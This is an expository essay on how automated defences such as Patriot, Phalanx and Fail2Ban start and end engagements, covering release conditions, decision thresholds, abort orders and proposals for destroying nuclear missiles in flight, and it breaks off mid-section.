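# Automatic stand-down in automated defensive systems, and taking back an engagement

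## What it means for an automated defence to stand down

An automated defensive system detects a threat and acts against it without a person deciding each case. Examples include air-defence batteries that fire on incoming missiles, programs that block hostile network traffic, and emergency cooling systems in nuclear reactors. The defensive act (firing, blocking, isolating, shutting down) is called an engagement, and an engagement against something that was not a threat is a false engagement. A stand-down is the end of a defence, when the system takes no new action and leaves its engaged state. Many such systems start by themselves but rely on a person to end the defence, and some of what they do before then cannot be undone.

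Automated defences are long established and widespread. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, to Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory during the Second World War, and they count at least 89 countries that have automatic air defences. The equivalents for computer networks are free software that anyone with a server can install.

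### Two systems, from trigger to release

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system that entered service in 1984. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and it can run in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, is critical of automatic mode.

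In automatic mode, the battery's radar scans the sky and its computer keeps a track, a running record of position and speed, for each object. The trigger is the software classifying a track as hostile and threatening. The software then works out the order in which to engage such tracks, according to the U.S. Army's *Field Manual No. 44-85*, and carries out the engagements itself. Once a missile is in the air, the battery is engaged, though an operator can still abort the missile. Release comes when the missile has hit or missed. The battery then returns to scanning, still in automatic mode, and the next hostile track will set off another launch. Someone chose the mode beforehand and a person may interrupt, but the whole cycle can run without further human input.

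Fail2Ban reads a server's log files, looks for failed logins, and blocks the network addresses they come from. Its *jail.conf* manual page defines three settings that control this: *maxretry*, the number of failures that counts as an attack; *findtime*, the period within which they must occur; and *bantime*, the length of the block. When an address reaches the limit, the program runs a command to ban it, typically by adding a firewall rule, and runs a second command to lift the ban when the ban time has passed. *Fail2ban bantime, findtime & maxretry Explained (with Examples)*, an unofficial guide from Fail2ban Recipes, gives the example of five failures in ten minutes and a ban of one hour. With those settings, an address that fails for the fifth time at 10:04 is blocked until 11:04.

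Fail2Ban starts and ends that hour-long ban without human action. The administrator had already chosen the numbers, listed any addresses the program must never ban, and switched on the "jail", Fail2Ban's term for a log filter paired with a blocking action.

An ordinary defence such as Fail2Ban can therefore release by itself, but a ban time of −1 makes its bans permanent. The program then behaves as a latch, which stays engaged after its trigger has gone until someone resets it. A household circuit breaker is a latch, since it stays off after the faulty kettle is unplugged. Even when bans are temporary, Fail2Ban stores them in a database and reinstates them after a restart, so a reboot does not count as a release.

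### Three levels of stand-down

"The system stood down" can mean that it stopped acting against one target, ended one episode of defence, or gave up its posture, which is its standing permission to engage. That permission can outlast any single engagement.

The clearest case of the first level is Phalanx, a radar-directed 20-millimetre gun that gives warships a last defence against anti-ship missiles. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, calls it the most widely deployed weapon of its type. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, in automatic mode the search radar picks up an inbound object at about 10 miles, a second radar locks on at 5, and the gun opens fire at about 2. It keeps firing until it registers a kill, meaning that the target has vanished from the radar or has abruptly changed speed and direction as the airframe breaks up. Then it switches to the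 next threat or ceases fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* also lists kill assessment and cease fire among the gun's automatic functions.

Phalanx therefore stands down from a single target as automatically as it attacks. But it then continues to search for threats, and no step in the sequence takes it out of automatic mode. The crew controls that setting from a panel, usually in the ship's combat information centre.

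An episode, meaning all the engagements that belong to one attack, is harder to define than a target. When a gun has destroyed the last missile on its radar, the radar cannot show whether the raid is over, since more missiles may be beyond its 10-mile range. American air defence uses warning levels to address this question. According to the Army Study Guide's summary, red means that an attack is imminent or in progress, yellow that one is probable, and white that one is improbable. Moving from red to white requires a judgement about the enemy that draws on much more than one radar picture.

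Fail2Ban has no equivalent of an episode. Each ban expires on its own timer, whether the address was acting alone or was one of ten thousand in a coordinated campaign. An administrator who tightened the settings during an attack, or shut down the login service altogether, has to notice that the attack has ended and reverse those changes.

An air-defence unit's posture includes its operating mode and its weapons control status, which tells crews how freely they may fire. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at aircraft positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. U.S. Air Force doctrine gives the area's air-defence commander this status as a tool for managing the battle, along with warning levels and the orders that govern fire at particular targets. People make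 all of these decisions. Fail2Ban's posture is the running jail, which stays just as ready to impose new bans however many it lifts.

The familiar complaint that automated defences start by themselves and do not stop by themselves is therefore wrong about single targets, at least for these systems, but mostly right about episodes and posture. One apparent exception is Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite published details suggesting that, when mounted on an unmanned vehicle, Trophy shuts down if the link to its remote operator fails. Such a shutdown would lower the system's posture automatically, but it would be triggered by the loss of supervision and could happen while the threat was still near.

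Standing down also means that someone may later have to re-arm the system, which means regaining permission to engage. This went badly wrong with Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, commanders had the batteries drop their launchers to standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode, but nothing could launch until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley writes that the commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode and showed a hostile track, the order had the effect of a command to fire. The first available launcher engaged, and with no ballistic missile to hit, its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

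The commanders had lowered half of the posture, so restoring that half was enough to complete an engagement that was already pending. The Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from engaging, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised the shot. This was the plainest form of a third-level stand-down. Patriot made no further launches in that campaign.

### Stopping, taking back and making good

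Standing down concerns what the system does next and does not determine what happens to an engagement already under way. Retraction means stopping or reversing an engagement that has begun, before or after it takes effect. A battery can stand down without retracting anything. For example, some of the US Army's fire-control orders stop new shots but let missiles already in flight continue to the target. Restoration is separate from both and means returning what was engaged to its earlier condition.

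Suppose a wholesaler runs Fail2Ban on its ordering site, with the settings given above. Forty people at a customer's office share one public address, and one of them, who has forgotten a new password, fails to log in five times by 10:04. The program bans the address, which blocks the whole office. This kind of false engagement is foreseeable, and Fail2ban Recipes suggests a more lenient limit of eight failures for shared office addresses. At 10:30 the customer's buyer, unable to reach the site, places a large order with a competitor. At 10:40 the administrator notices the ban and lifts it.

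Lifting the ban is a complete retraction as far as the firewall is concerned, because the address can connect just as it could at ten o'clock. But the order is still lost. If nobody had noticed the ban, the automatic release at 11:04 would also have reopened the connection without recovering any of the lost business. Restoration would mean winning the order back or compensating somebody, which is work for the sales department. The gap between retraction and restoration is wider with Patriot. An operator may be able to retract a missile while it is in flight, but restoration is impossible after it hits.

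### Releasing too early and too late

A system that stands down automatically needs a release condition, which must be met before it does so. Any such condition can produce a premature release, where the system stands down while the threat is still real, or a late release, where it keeps defending after the threat has gone or against something that was never a threat.

Fail2Ban lifts a ban after a set time. It could hardly rely on direct evidence about the attacker, since the firewall rejects connections from the banned address and a rejected connection leaves no failed login for the program to count. Many bans will therefore end while a persistent attacker is still trying. With five failures allowed and one-hour bans, the attacker gets about five guesses an hour, or 120 a day, which is far too few to guess a decent password. An optional setting, shown in the copy of the default configuration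 at git.ari.lt, doubles the ban for each repeat offence. Four bans then last fifteen hours in total, and the attacker gets 20 guesses in that time instead of 75. Early release therefore does little harm here, but late release may do more, as when the wholesaler lost an order.

Standing down too early or too late has different consequences for a gun. As NavWeaps describes Phalanx, a missile that dropped off the radar for some other reason would pass the same test as a destroyed one. Phalanx would presumably pick it up again, since it never stops searching, but with the missile two miles out it would have only seconds to do so. If the gun stands down too late, it fires at wreckage and has fewer rounds left for the next missile. The earliest version carried 990 rounds and fired 3,000 a minute, so about twenty seconds of shooting emptied it, and reloading took between 10 and 30 minutes.

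A ship can make the same two errors in setting its posture. In 1987 two Iraqi Exocet missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was in standby. In 1991 the Phalanx on USS *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released, and four rounds struck *Missouri*, though nobody was hurt. Neither ship had just come out of an engagement, so these were not failures of a release decision as such. They illustrate the risks of a lowered and a raised posture, but two incidents can't settle which risk is larger in general.

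### Approval and veto

A person can control such a system by approval, where it waits for a yes before acting, or by veto, where it acts unless the person says no in time. Patriot has two modes, one of each kind, and Phalanx offers the same choice. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, the Phalanx gun in manual mode displays a "recommend fire" indication and the operator fires, while in automatic mode the operator has an override to disengage a target. Writers on autonomous weapons often call approval "human in the loop" and veto "human on the loop".

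An operator who does nothing, whether absent, confused or ten seconds behind events, blocks every engagement if the system requires approval but permits every engagement if the system only allows a veto. Hawley argues that Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement, even with a veto, and he regards such a system as in effect fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reach a similar view from a study of 28 air-defence systems. They argue that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, a role they describe as minimal and yet impossibly complex.

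Debate about these weapons nearly always applies the distinction between approval and veto to firing, but it applies equally to release. A latch puts release under approval, because the defence continues until someone resets it. A timed ban puts release under veto at most, because it ends at a set time unless an administrator extends it. The choices for engagement and release are independent, so a designer could let a system engage only on approval and release by itself, or engage by itself and release only on approval. Patriot in automatic mode is close to the second arrangement where posture is concerned, because if the crew does nothing, each launch goes ahead and the permission for the next one stays in force.

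## Why engagement is automatic and stand-down is left to people

The usual arrangement, in which a machine starts the defence and a person ends it, rests on four premises:

1. Time: an attack may leave seconds to respond, while its end leaves hours to decide.
2. Cost: missing an attack is worse than defending needlessly.
3. Evidence: a threat produces a signal, but the absence of a threat produces only silence.
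4. Responsibility: somebody should own the decision that the danger has passed.

Time and cost are good reasons to start a defence automatically, at least where the defence itself does little harm. They are much less help in deciding whether a person or the system should end it. Evidence and responsibility are relevant to that decision, but they favour a person only if the person has information the system lacks.

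### Time

An anti-ship missile two miles out leaves a Phalanx gun a few seconds to stop it. Network defenders can face similar deadlines. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, lists decisions that cannot wait for a person, such as slowing a burst of logins with stolen passwords or isolating a machine that is sending out stolen data. It predicts that an organisation that required approval for each such action would soon drop the requirement because it would be the bottleneck. Attackers are also getting faster. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a proposal for network defence by AI agents, cites the breach that the AI company Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents carried out thousands of actions at machine speed.

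No such deadline applies once the attack is over. If leaving the defence running causes few problems, a person can review the situation a few hours later.

This assumes the engagement was right. A false engagement does harm from its first second until something stops it, and Phalanx fires just as fast at a cloud of decoys as at a missile. The wholesaler in the earlier example lost its order 26 minutes into a one-hour ban, so it did not help the customer that an administrator had all day to review the ban. A slow release is acceptable only after a true engagement, and the system cannot reliably tell which engagements are true, since it would not have made the false ones if it could.

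People may also be poorly prepared to stand a system down. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recalls an irony that Bainbridge identified four decades ago: the more reliable the automation, the less often people have to take over, and the less practised they are when they do. If a system seldom engages, someone whose only task is to end its defence gets hardly any practice.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, predicted that each success with AI in weapons would push people further out of the decision, first into supervision and finally into the role of a "killswitch operator". They had no data for this prediction. If they are right, people are left with the stand-down because it is the one part of the job that doesn't demand speed, which would explain the arrangement but not justify it.

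When a machine has to act quickly, a person can still decide beforehand what it may do. Feldman and his co-authors describe how this works on warships with Aegis, a US Navy combat system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of automatic behaviour that the captain can then activate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope" for defending networks, within which the machine may act quickly as long as the organisation can reverse the action soon enough. Neither method is specific to starting a defence, so the people who decide in advance when a system may engage could decide at the same time when it must release.

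### Cost, and the rule for engaging

Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *L* the loss if nobody opposes it, and *H* the harm that the defence itself does. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, and defending costs *H*. The system should therefore engage when

*pL* > *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/*L*.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses this rule to explain why the body's defences, such as panic and vomiting, so often go off when there is no threat. His example is a noise that may be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 100. An animal that flees at that level of risk will run from nothing 99 times out of 100, even though its alarm system is working properly.

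In his version, Nesse assumes that the response prevents all of the loss. If a defence prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, the threshold rises to *H*/(*eL*), so when a defence works half the time, the threat must be twice as probable to justify the defence's harm.

Research on network intrusions has produced the same kind of rule. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that, in its model, a defender's best policy is to act once the probability of an intrusion, calculated from alerts and login attempts, reaches a fixed threshold. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) treats the problem as a game against an attacker who may not have found a given part of the network, may have found it, or may have taken it over. With these three possibilities, the threshold becomes a curve that separates the cases where waiting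 is best from those where acting is best.

Assuming that a miss is worse than a false alarm thus means assuming that *H*/*L* is small, and researchers have measured this ratio for some defences. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* tests a factory controller that stops using a sensor when its readings look tampered with. Even in this one kind of factory, the difference in harm between a miss and a false alarm varied widely. In the first experiment, wrongly dropping a sensor raised costs by 1 to 4%, while an undetected attack on the energy sensor raised them by 62 to 75%. If dropping the sensor would have prevented all of that damage, the controller should drop it whenever the chance of an attack exceeds a threshold between 1 and 6%. In the second experiment, where each remaining sensor mattered more, a false alarm raised costs by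 5 to 13% and the same attack raised them by 33%, which puts the threshold between 15 and 39% on the same assumption. Undetected attacks that skewed the inventory or spoilage readings barely changed costs in either experiment, so there was little to gain from defending against them.

It can also reverse. When a weapon fires at something harmless, the victims are people who threatened nobody. Call that harm *F*. It occurs only if the threat was not real, so its expected size is (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving aside the cost of the ammunition and any harm to actual attackers, firing is justified when

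*pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*L* + *F*).

If an aircraft approaching a ship might be an airliner carrying as many people as the ship's crew, the crew needs to be more than 50% sure that it is attacking before they fire. If the airliner would carry four times as many people, they need to be 80% sure, far above the 1% in the lion example.

Suppose that a hospital's network defence isolates the server that holds patients' records. The doctors lose the records whether or not an attack was under way, so *H* is large in every case, and if it exceeds *L*, no probability of an attack justifies the isolation. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose rules for automated network defence that take account of this. They borrow an idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only within a stated set of conditions. In their worked example, a defensive agent may isolate an individual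 machine on its own authority if the machine is not part of a live service. The agent needs two people's approval to isolate anything that customers depend on, and it may never revoke credentials across a whole organisation. To show what can go wrong, they imagine an agent that sees thousands of files being renamed on a critical server, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The files were being renamed as part of a planned migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers were using.

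The premise about the harm of defending therefore justifies automatic engagement where that harm is small, which is also where a late release matters least. If the harm is great, the premise fails and a prompt release becomes urgent.

### The same rule at release

Applying the rule again every hour shows when to stop. *L* now means the loss from leaving the threat unopposed for the next hour, and *H* the harm of defending for that hour. The defence should continue while *pL* exceeds *H* and end when *p* falls below *H*/*L*. The threshold probability is therefore the same for starting and stopping, unless switching on and off carries its own penalty, which would move the two thresholds apart.

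A defence that engages on a 1% chance of danger should continue until the chance falls below 1%, so defences with small downsides against terrible threats ought to last a long time. But the rule doesn't specify who should apply it, and a program that can estimate *p* well enough to start a defence has at least some basis for estimating it again later.

Pest control has worked out the release side in more detail than most fields, because the managers of an eradication programme must at some point declare that the last rat is dead. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, review the methods. Many programmes follow a rule of thumb, typically two years without a detection for animals and three to five for weeds. The reviewers object that such periods take no account of what a mistake would cost in either direction. They describe an alternative that minimises the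 total expected cost, which *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* applies to two infested sites. If the managers declare success *m* months after the last sighting, the expected cost is

(*m* − 1)·*C* + *P*(*m*)·*E*,

where *C* is the monthly cost of carrying on, *P*(*m*) the probability that ants remain despite *m* months without a sighting, and *E* the cost of having declared success wrongly. Monitoring came to about 40,000 yen a month at each site, with another 10,000 or so for pesticide during the first six months. The first term grows every month and the second shrinks, and the best month to stop is the one where their sum is lowest.

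Under the hourly rule, another hour of defence is worth having because it protects, whereas in the ant formula another month of looking is worth having only because it may reveal a surviving ant. A real stand-down decision has to weigh both the protection and the information gained by waiting.

With either approach, it is hard to put a figure on the harm a mistake would do. Ramsey and his co-authors point out that a wrong declaration can lead to the loss of a species or damage an agency's reputation, and that many managers simply try to avoid that error. The commander of an air-defence battery would have the same trouble putting a figure on a premature release, and would probably also just try to avoid one.

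### What silence proves

A release decision depends on how quickly *p* falls while nothing happens. Suppose that a real attacker would reveal himself at an average rate of *r* times an hour. The chance that he stays hidden for *t* hours is exp(−*rt*), whereas a harmless source stays quiet for certain. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the threat is real after *t* quiet hours is

*p*·exp(−*rt*) / (*p*·exp(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*).

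The table is for a system that estimated a 90% probability of attack when it engaged. It shows the probability that remains if a real attacker would reveal himself once an hour, and if the defence hides him so well that he would do so only once every ten hours.

| Quiet hours | *r* = 1 an hour | *r* = 0.1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 12 | under 0.001 | 0.73 |
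| 24 | under 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 48 | under 0.001 | 0.07 |

Three quiet hours are strong evidence at the higher rate but almost none at the lower rate. Getting below a 1% threshold takes just under 7 hours at the higher rate and about 68 hours at the lower.

A defence can lower *r* by working. Fail2Ban is an extreme case, because a banned address leaves nothing in the log. *r* is then zero, the exponential stays at 1, and the probability stays at 0.9 however long the ban lasts. If the log were the only source of information, and attackers never gave up, the ban should last for ever. Avoidance in anxiety has a similar effect. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* notes that successfully avoiding a situation that is in fact safe can, at worst, provide no evidence either way. The person learns from the occasions when they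 did not avoid it, and a firewall rule that blocks without interruption provides no such occasions.

The starting probability matters as much as the silence. Ramsey and his co-authors illustrate this with two islands where managers have laid poison for rats, one with complete coverage and the other with large gaps. Equal searches afterwards find no rats on either island, but there is more reason to believe that the first is clear. Their arithmetic is the same as the formula above, except that they directly state the chance that the search would have found a survivor. If the managers begin 80% confident of success, a search with a 60% chance of finding a survivor is enough to take them past 90%. If they begin at 50%, the search needs a 90% chance of finding one. Whether a release is well founded therefore depends partly on how good the evidence was when the system engaged, which is a reason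 to keep that evidence.

The best evidence against this premise comes from epidemics. Plank, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities*, calculated when New Zealand could have been 95% sure that its first Covid-19 outbreak was over. The last reported case was on 22 May 2020. If the health service had been finding every infection, the date was 1 June, and if it had been finding only 40% of them, the date was just five days later, on 6 June. (The government declared the outbreak over on 8 June.) On these figures, an absence of reported cases can be strong evidence that an outbreak is over even when detection is poor.

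*An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations* (Parag, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the share of cases that go unreported varies over time, the calculated chance that an epidemic has ended comes out too high, and officials may declare the end too soon. The New Zealand result does not rule out this danger, because Plank's team assumed a constant share that they knew at least roughly. A defence that suppresses its own evidence is closer to the situation Parag's team describes, because detection changes when the defence begins.

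The end of an epidemic should also be easier to detect than the end of a human attack. A virus persists only by infecting more people, some of whom fall ill and see a doctor. Surviving rats also breed and become easier to find. But an intruder in a network can stay inactive for months and remain just as dangerous, and one who knows the release condition has a motive to do so.

One part of the New Zealand method does carry over to automated defences. Each infected person passed the virus to about two others on average before the restrictions, and to fewer than one while they were in force. When Plank and his colleagues calculated the chance that the outbreak was over, they assumed that the restrictions had ended and that the virus was spreading at the earlier rate again. Similarly, the decision to stop an automated defence should depend on whether the threat would return without it, which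 can't be determined from a lack of attacks in a log recorded behind a firewall.

A person can help here by bringing in evidence that the defence has not filtered. The wholesaler's administrator can phone the customer to ask whether somebody has forgotten a password, and a commander may have an intelligence report about the enemy's remaining missiles. But a person who only counts quiet days does no more than a timer would. The World Health Organization's rule of thumb for Ebola is close to this, since officials can declare an outbreak over after two maximum incubation periods without a case. Plank's team still present their model as an aid to human judgement rather than a replacement for it, because officials can consider individual cases and local circumstances that the model leaves out.

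### Who owns the decision

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the fullest statement of the argument from responsibility. It takes up the "responsibility gap", a term from the philosopher Matthias. As a learning system's behaviour comes to depend more on its training and less on its designer, it becomes harder to hold anyone fairly responsible for what it does. Frameworks for governing AI therefore name a person who is accountable for a system's risks. Naming someone helps before anything goes wrong as well as afterwards, because people take more care over decisions they expect to have to justify. An officer who must sign a statement that the raid is over will presumably look harder at the evidence first.

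The same argument applies more strongly to firing, since a launch can kill people and a stand-down usually doesn't do so directly. If responsibility required a person at every decision, the case against Patriot's automatic mode would be stronger than the case against automatic release. Defenders of the usual arrangement can reply that there is no time for a person to decide at the start. That is true, but then their argument depends on time rather than responsibility. They can also say that whoever set the system's limits is responsible for the engagements that follow. That seems right, and it is equally true of release. An administrator who sets a one-hour ban has decided when the ban will end, and can answer for that choice.

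Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, raise a different doubt, about how much the operator affects the outcome. They separate role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to an operator, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to what happens. They use information theory to measure causal responsibility, including for a weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets with some human involvement. The measured human contribution is often small, even when the operator is given major functions. Such an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed when the system fails despite having had little power to prevent it.

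The model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how the person and the machine behave. It also ignores timing, which is a serious omission for a decision about when to stop. Its main lesson probably still holds. An operator who watches a display fed by the system's own sensors, and presses reset when it goes blank, adds little beyond formal approval, while one with an independent source of information could change the outcome. Whether a person should be responsible for the stand-down therefore depends largely on what that person can find out.

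### How far the generalisation holds

Phalanx and Fail2Ban end their own engagements, and other timed network blocks also expire on their own. Latches, by contrast, stay engaged, and rules require reactor protection systems to complete a protective action once it has begun.

The generalisation is also weaker in network security, where people often decide when to start a response as well as when to end it. Kang and her co-authors write that fully unattended cyber defence is not yet common practice. According to *BlueSTAR*, security teams have long had software that runs scripted responses, but analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy. *Self-Healing by design* (2026), a paper on cyber defences modelled on the immune system, sets out three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the system takes no action by itself that could interfere with operations. At the middle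 level, it may make limited changes to its configuration, but several actions still need a person's approval. At the highest level, it may take high-stakes decisions without a person and rewrite its own rules to respond or recover quickly.

*SecODD* even includes an automatic stand-down of the agent's posture. Whenever its information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent loses its authority to isolate machines and can only advise. If a rehearsal of its recovery procedure fails, its authority to act lapses until somebody retests the procedure. This reverses the usual arrangement, since the permission to engage expires automatically and people have to restore it. The design is still on paper, and Kang and her colleagues checked it against invented scenarios but did not measure it in a working security team.

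*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that autonomous cyber defences "often lack real-time override by design" because they are built for speed. The paper gives no data for this, and the results of its own search are evidence against it. Every government defensive system the researchers could find in public sources, including threat-hunting tools at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, detects and alerts while an analyst authorises each action. They had to invent an autonomous defence to have one to assess. The claim could still be true, because governments may well have systems that they do not disclose, and the search left out commercial products.

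An override, which lets a person end an engagement, also differs from a release, which ends it automatically. Fail2Ban's one-hour ban has both, since it expires on its own and someone can lift it sooner. A permanent ban has only an override, so a mistake lasts until somebody notices it. If a defence ran on a timer and accepted no commands, nobody could correct its mistakes, but they would end when the timer ran out.

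## What can be taken back after an engagement

How much an override can undo depends on how far the engagement has gone. An engagement begins as an order, before the system has released anything. It is then under way, with a missile in the air or a new blocking rule on its way to the machines that will enforce it, and finally it takes effect.

A defender who cancels an order before the system carries it out loses only time. To retract an engagement that is under way, the defender must be able to reach whatever the system released and make it harmless. After the engagement takes effect, the defender can only try to reverse the effect, which is easy for a firewall rule and impossible for an aircraft that has been shot down.

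The timing of the harm also differs. A missile does all its harm on impact, so a crew that notices a mistake has to act during the flight. A Fail2Ban ban takes effect almost as soon as the program orders it, which leaves no time to catch it beforehand. But its harm builds up while the ban lasts, so an administrator who lifts it halfway through still prevents the rest of the harm.

### The Army's five ways of stopping

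US Army air-defence units have several orders for stopping, which differ mainly in what happens to missiles already launched. The Department of the Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense* lists them among its fire-control orders, which govern individual engagements regardless of the general weapons control status. THAAD, in the fourth row, is another American missile-defence system.

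| Order | What the unit does | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Stops engaging a particular target, as an emergency | Must not intercept; the unit diverts or destroys them if technically possible |
| Cease fire | Refrains from firing at an object but keeps tracking it | Continue to the target |
| Cease engagement | Stops the firing sequence against a particular target | Continue to the target |
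| Engage hold | Keeps a Patriot or THAAD system in automatic mode from engaging a particular target | Continue to the target |
| Stop fire | Halts the engagement sequence for a time because the unit itself is unsafe | No instruction |

What should happen to a missile in flight depends on why the unit is stopping. Cease fire is normally used when two batteries are about to fire at the same enemy bomber. One battery holds back to save its missiles, but keeps tracking the bomber in case the other misses. Any missile already in the air is heading for a real enemy, so destroying it would waste a good shot. If the target turns out to be an airliner, however, the missile has to be stopped, and only hold fire does that.

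In automatic mode, engage hold lets an operator exempt one doubtful track from engagement while the battery keeps defending against the others. Without it, the crew would have to take the whole system out of automatic mode.

Stop fire is an order to halt a launcher that has become dangerous, and it has nothing to do with the target. Anyone in the unit may give it, because a crew member who sees the danger needs to halt the launcher immediately. The engagement may continue once the crew has corrected the fault.

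A single "stop" command would have to treat all these cases alike. If it destroyed missiles in flight, stopping because of a fault in one launcher could also end a good intercept. If it let them continue, nobody could save the airliner. With five orders, however, someone under pressure may choose the wrong one, and the names don't make the differences clear. In ordinary English, "cease fire" sounds at least as final as "hold fire", but it lets a missile already in flight continue.

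The words "if technically possible" limit hold fire, because some missiles accept no commands after launch. The order also has to reach the unit. A unit that has lost all contact with its headquarters and its neighbours normally fights on under the rules in force when contact failed, and it still adopts any change to those rules that was already scheduled. Headquarters can therefore schedule tighter rules in advance, but it can't take back a particular shot once contact is lost.

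### The point of no return

Even with a working link to the missile, someone has to discover the mistake in time. Suppose that an interceptor flies for *T* seconds, that an order to abort takes *d* seconds to pass, and that mistakes come to light at a steady random rate, after *m* seconds on average. The share of mistakes that surface early enough is then

1 − exp(−(*T* − *d*)/*m*).

If mistakes take 30 seconds on average to discover and the interceptor flies for 20 seconds, about 49% are discovered before it arrives. If the order to abort takes 8 seconds to relay, it must be sent within 12 seconds of launch, and only about 33% of mistakes are discovered by then.

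These figures are illustrative, but the formula can show which improvements would help most. Instant orders would bring the share back up to 49%. Halving the time it takes to discover a mistake, with the order still taking 8 seconds, would raise it to 55%. Delaying the launch by ten seconds while the crew checks the target would raise it to 52%, though a battery under attack may not be able to wait that long. None of this applies to Phalanx, because its rounds carry no receiver and can't be taken back once they leave the barrel.

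The formula is optimistic because it only holds if every mistake eventually comes to light, at the same steady rate. Some mistakes are found only when somebody examines the wreckage. If half of all mistakes were like this, the 33% would fall to about 16%.

The ability to abort also changes when it makes sense to fire. The rule given earlier for weapons, *p* > *F*/(*L* + *F*), assumed that every false engagement does its full harm *F* to innocent people. Now suppose that the crew can abort a share *s* of its false engagements in time, and never aborts a true one. The expected harm to innocent people falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*F*, and the rule becomes

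*p* > (1 − *s*)*F* / (*L* + (1 − *s*)*F*).

In the earlier example of an airliner carrying four times as many people as the ship's crew, being able to abort a third of mistaken launches lowers the threshold for firing from 80% to 73%. A crew that can take back some of its shots should therefore fire on weaker evidence, which will lead to more false launches.

On average the crew is still better off if it knows how often the abort works. If it believes it can catch 49% of its mistakes when the true figure is 33%, it will fire whenever it is more than 67% sure. When it is between 67% and 73% sure, it will fire when it should hold back.

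### Destroying nuclear missiles in flight

People, not machines, order nuclear missile launches, but the dispute over whether they should be able to take back a launch covers most of the problems that any recall mechanism would face.

Unlike bombers, missiles cannot turn back after launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American group that campaigns on nuclear risks, points out that they also have no mechanism for destroying themselves after a mistaken launch. Test missiles do have one, which a range safety officer can use to blow up the missile in flight. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, an officer destroyed its boosters by remote control.

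Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed extending this to missiles on duty. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the United States had in effect already promised to do so. In the Accidents Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy its own weapon after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors, and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to destroy a missile after such a launch.

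His system would detect a launch, report it to a control centre, let the people with authority to launch decide whether to abort, send a coded signal to the missile by satellite, and tell the other countries concerned. The radio link would be easy. He calculated that a satellite in high orbit would need no more than 12 watts to reach warheads in flight.

Proving that the missile had been disabled would be harder. Disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but the country in its path could not confirm that it had worked and might retaliate. Radar could detect the explosion of an ordinary charge, although a hostile government could fake one and leave the warhead intact. Frankel therefore also considered detonating the warhead in space at a very low yield, so that satellites could confirm its destruction from the X-rays.

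#### The stolen command

The main objection is that an enemy might obtain the destruct command and use it to disarm the country that built the weapons. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) traces this objection to General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command. Power warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let agents with the right knowledge turn the weapons into duds. His command refused to put destruct charges on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in midflight.

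Frankel first replied that an enemy would be very unlikely to guess the command. It would be a random 32-digit binary number, with about 4.3 billion possible values, and the missile would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 tries, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million. Intercepting one code would not help an enemy predict the next, because each would be a fresh random number.

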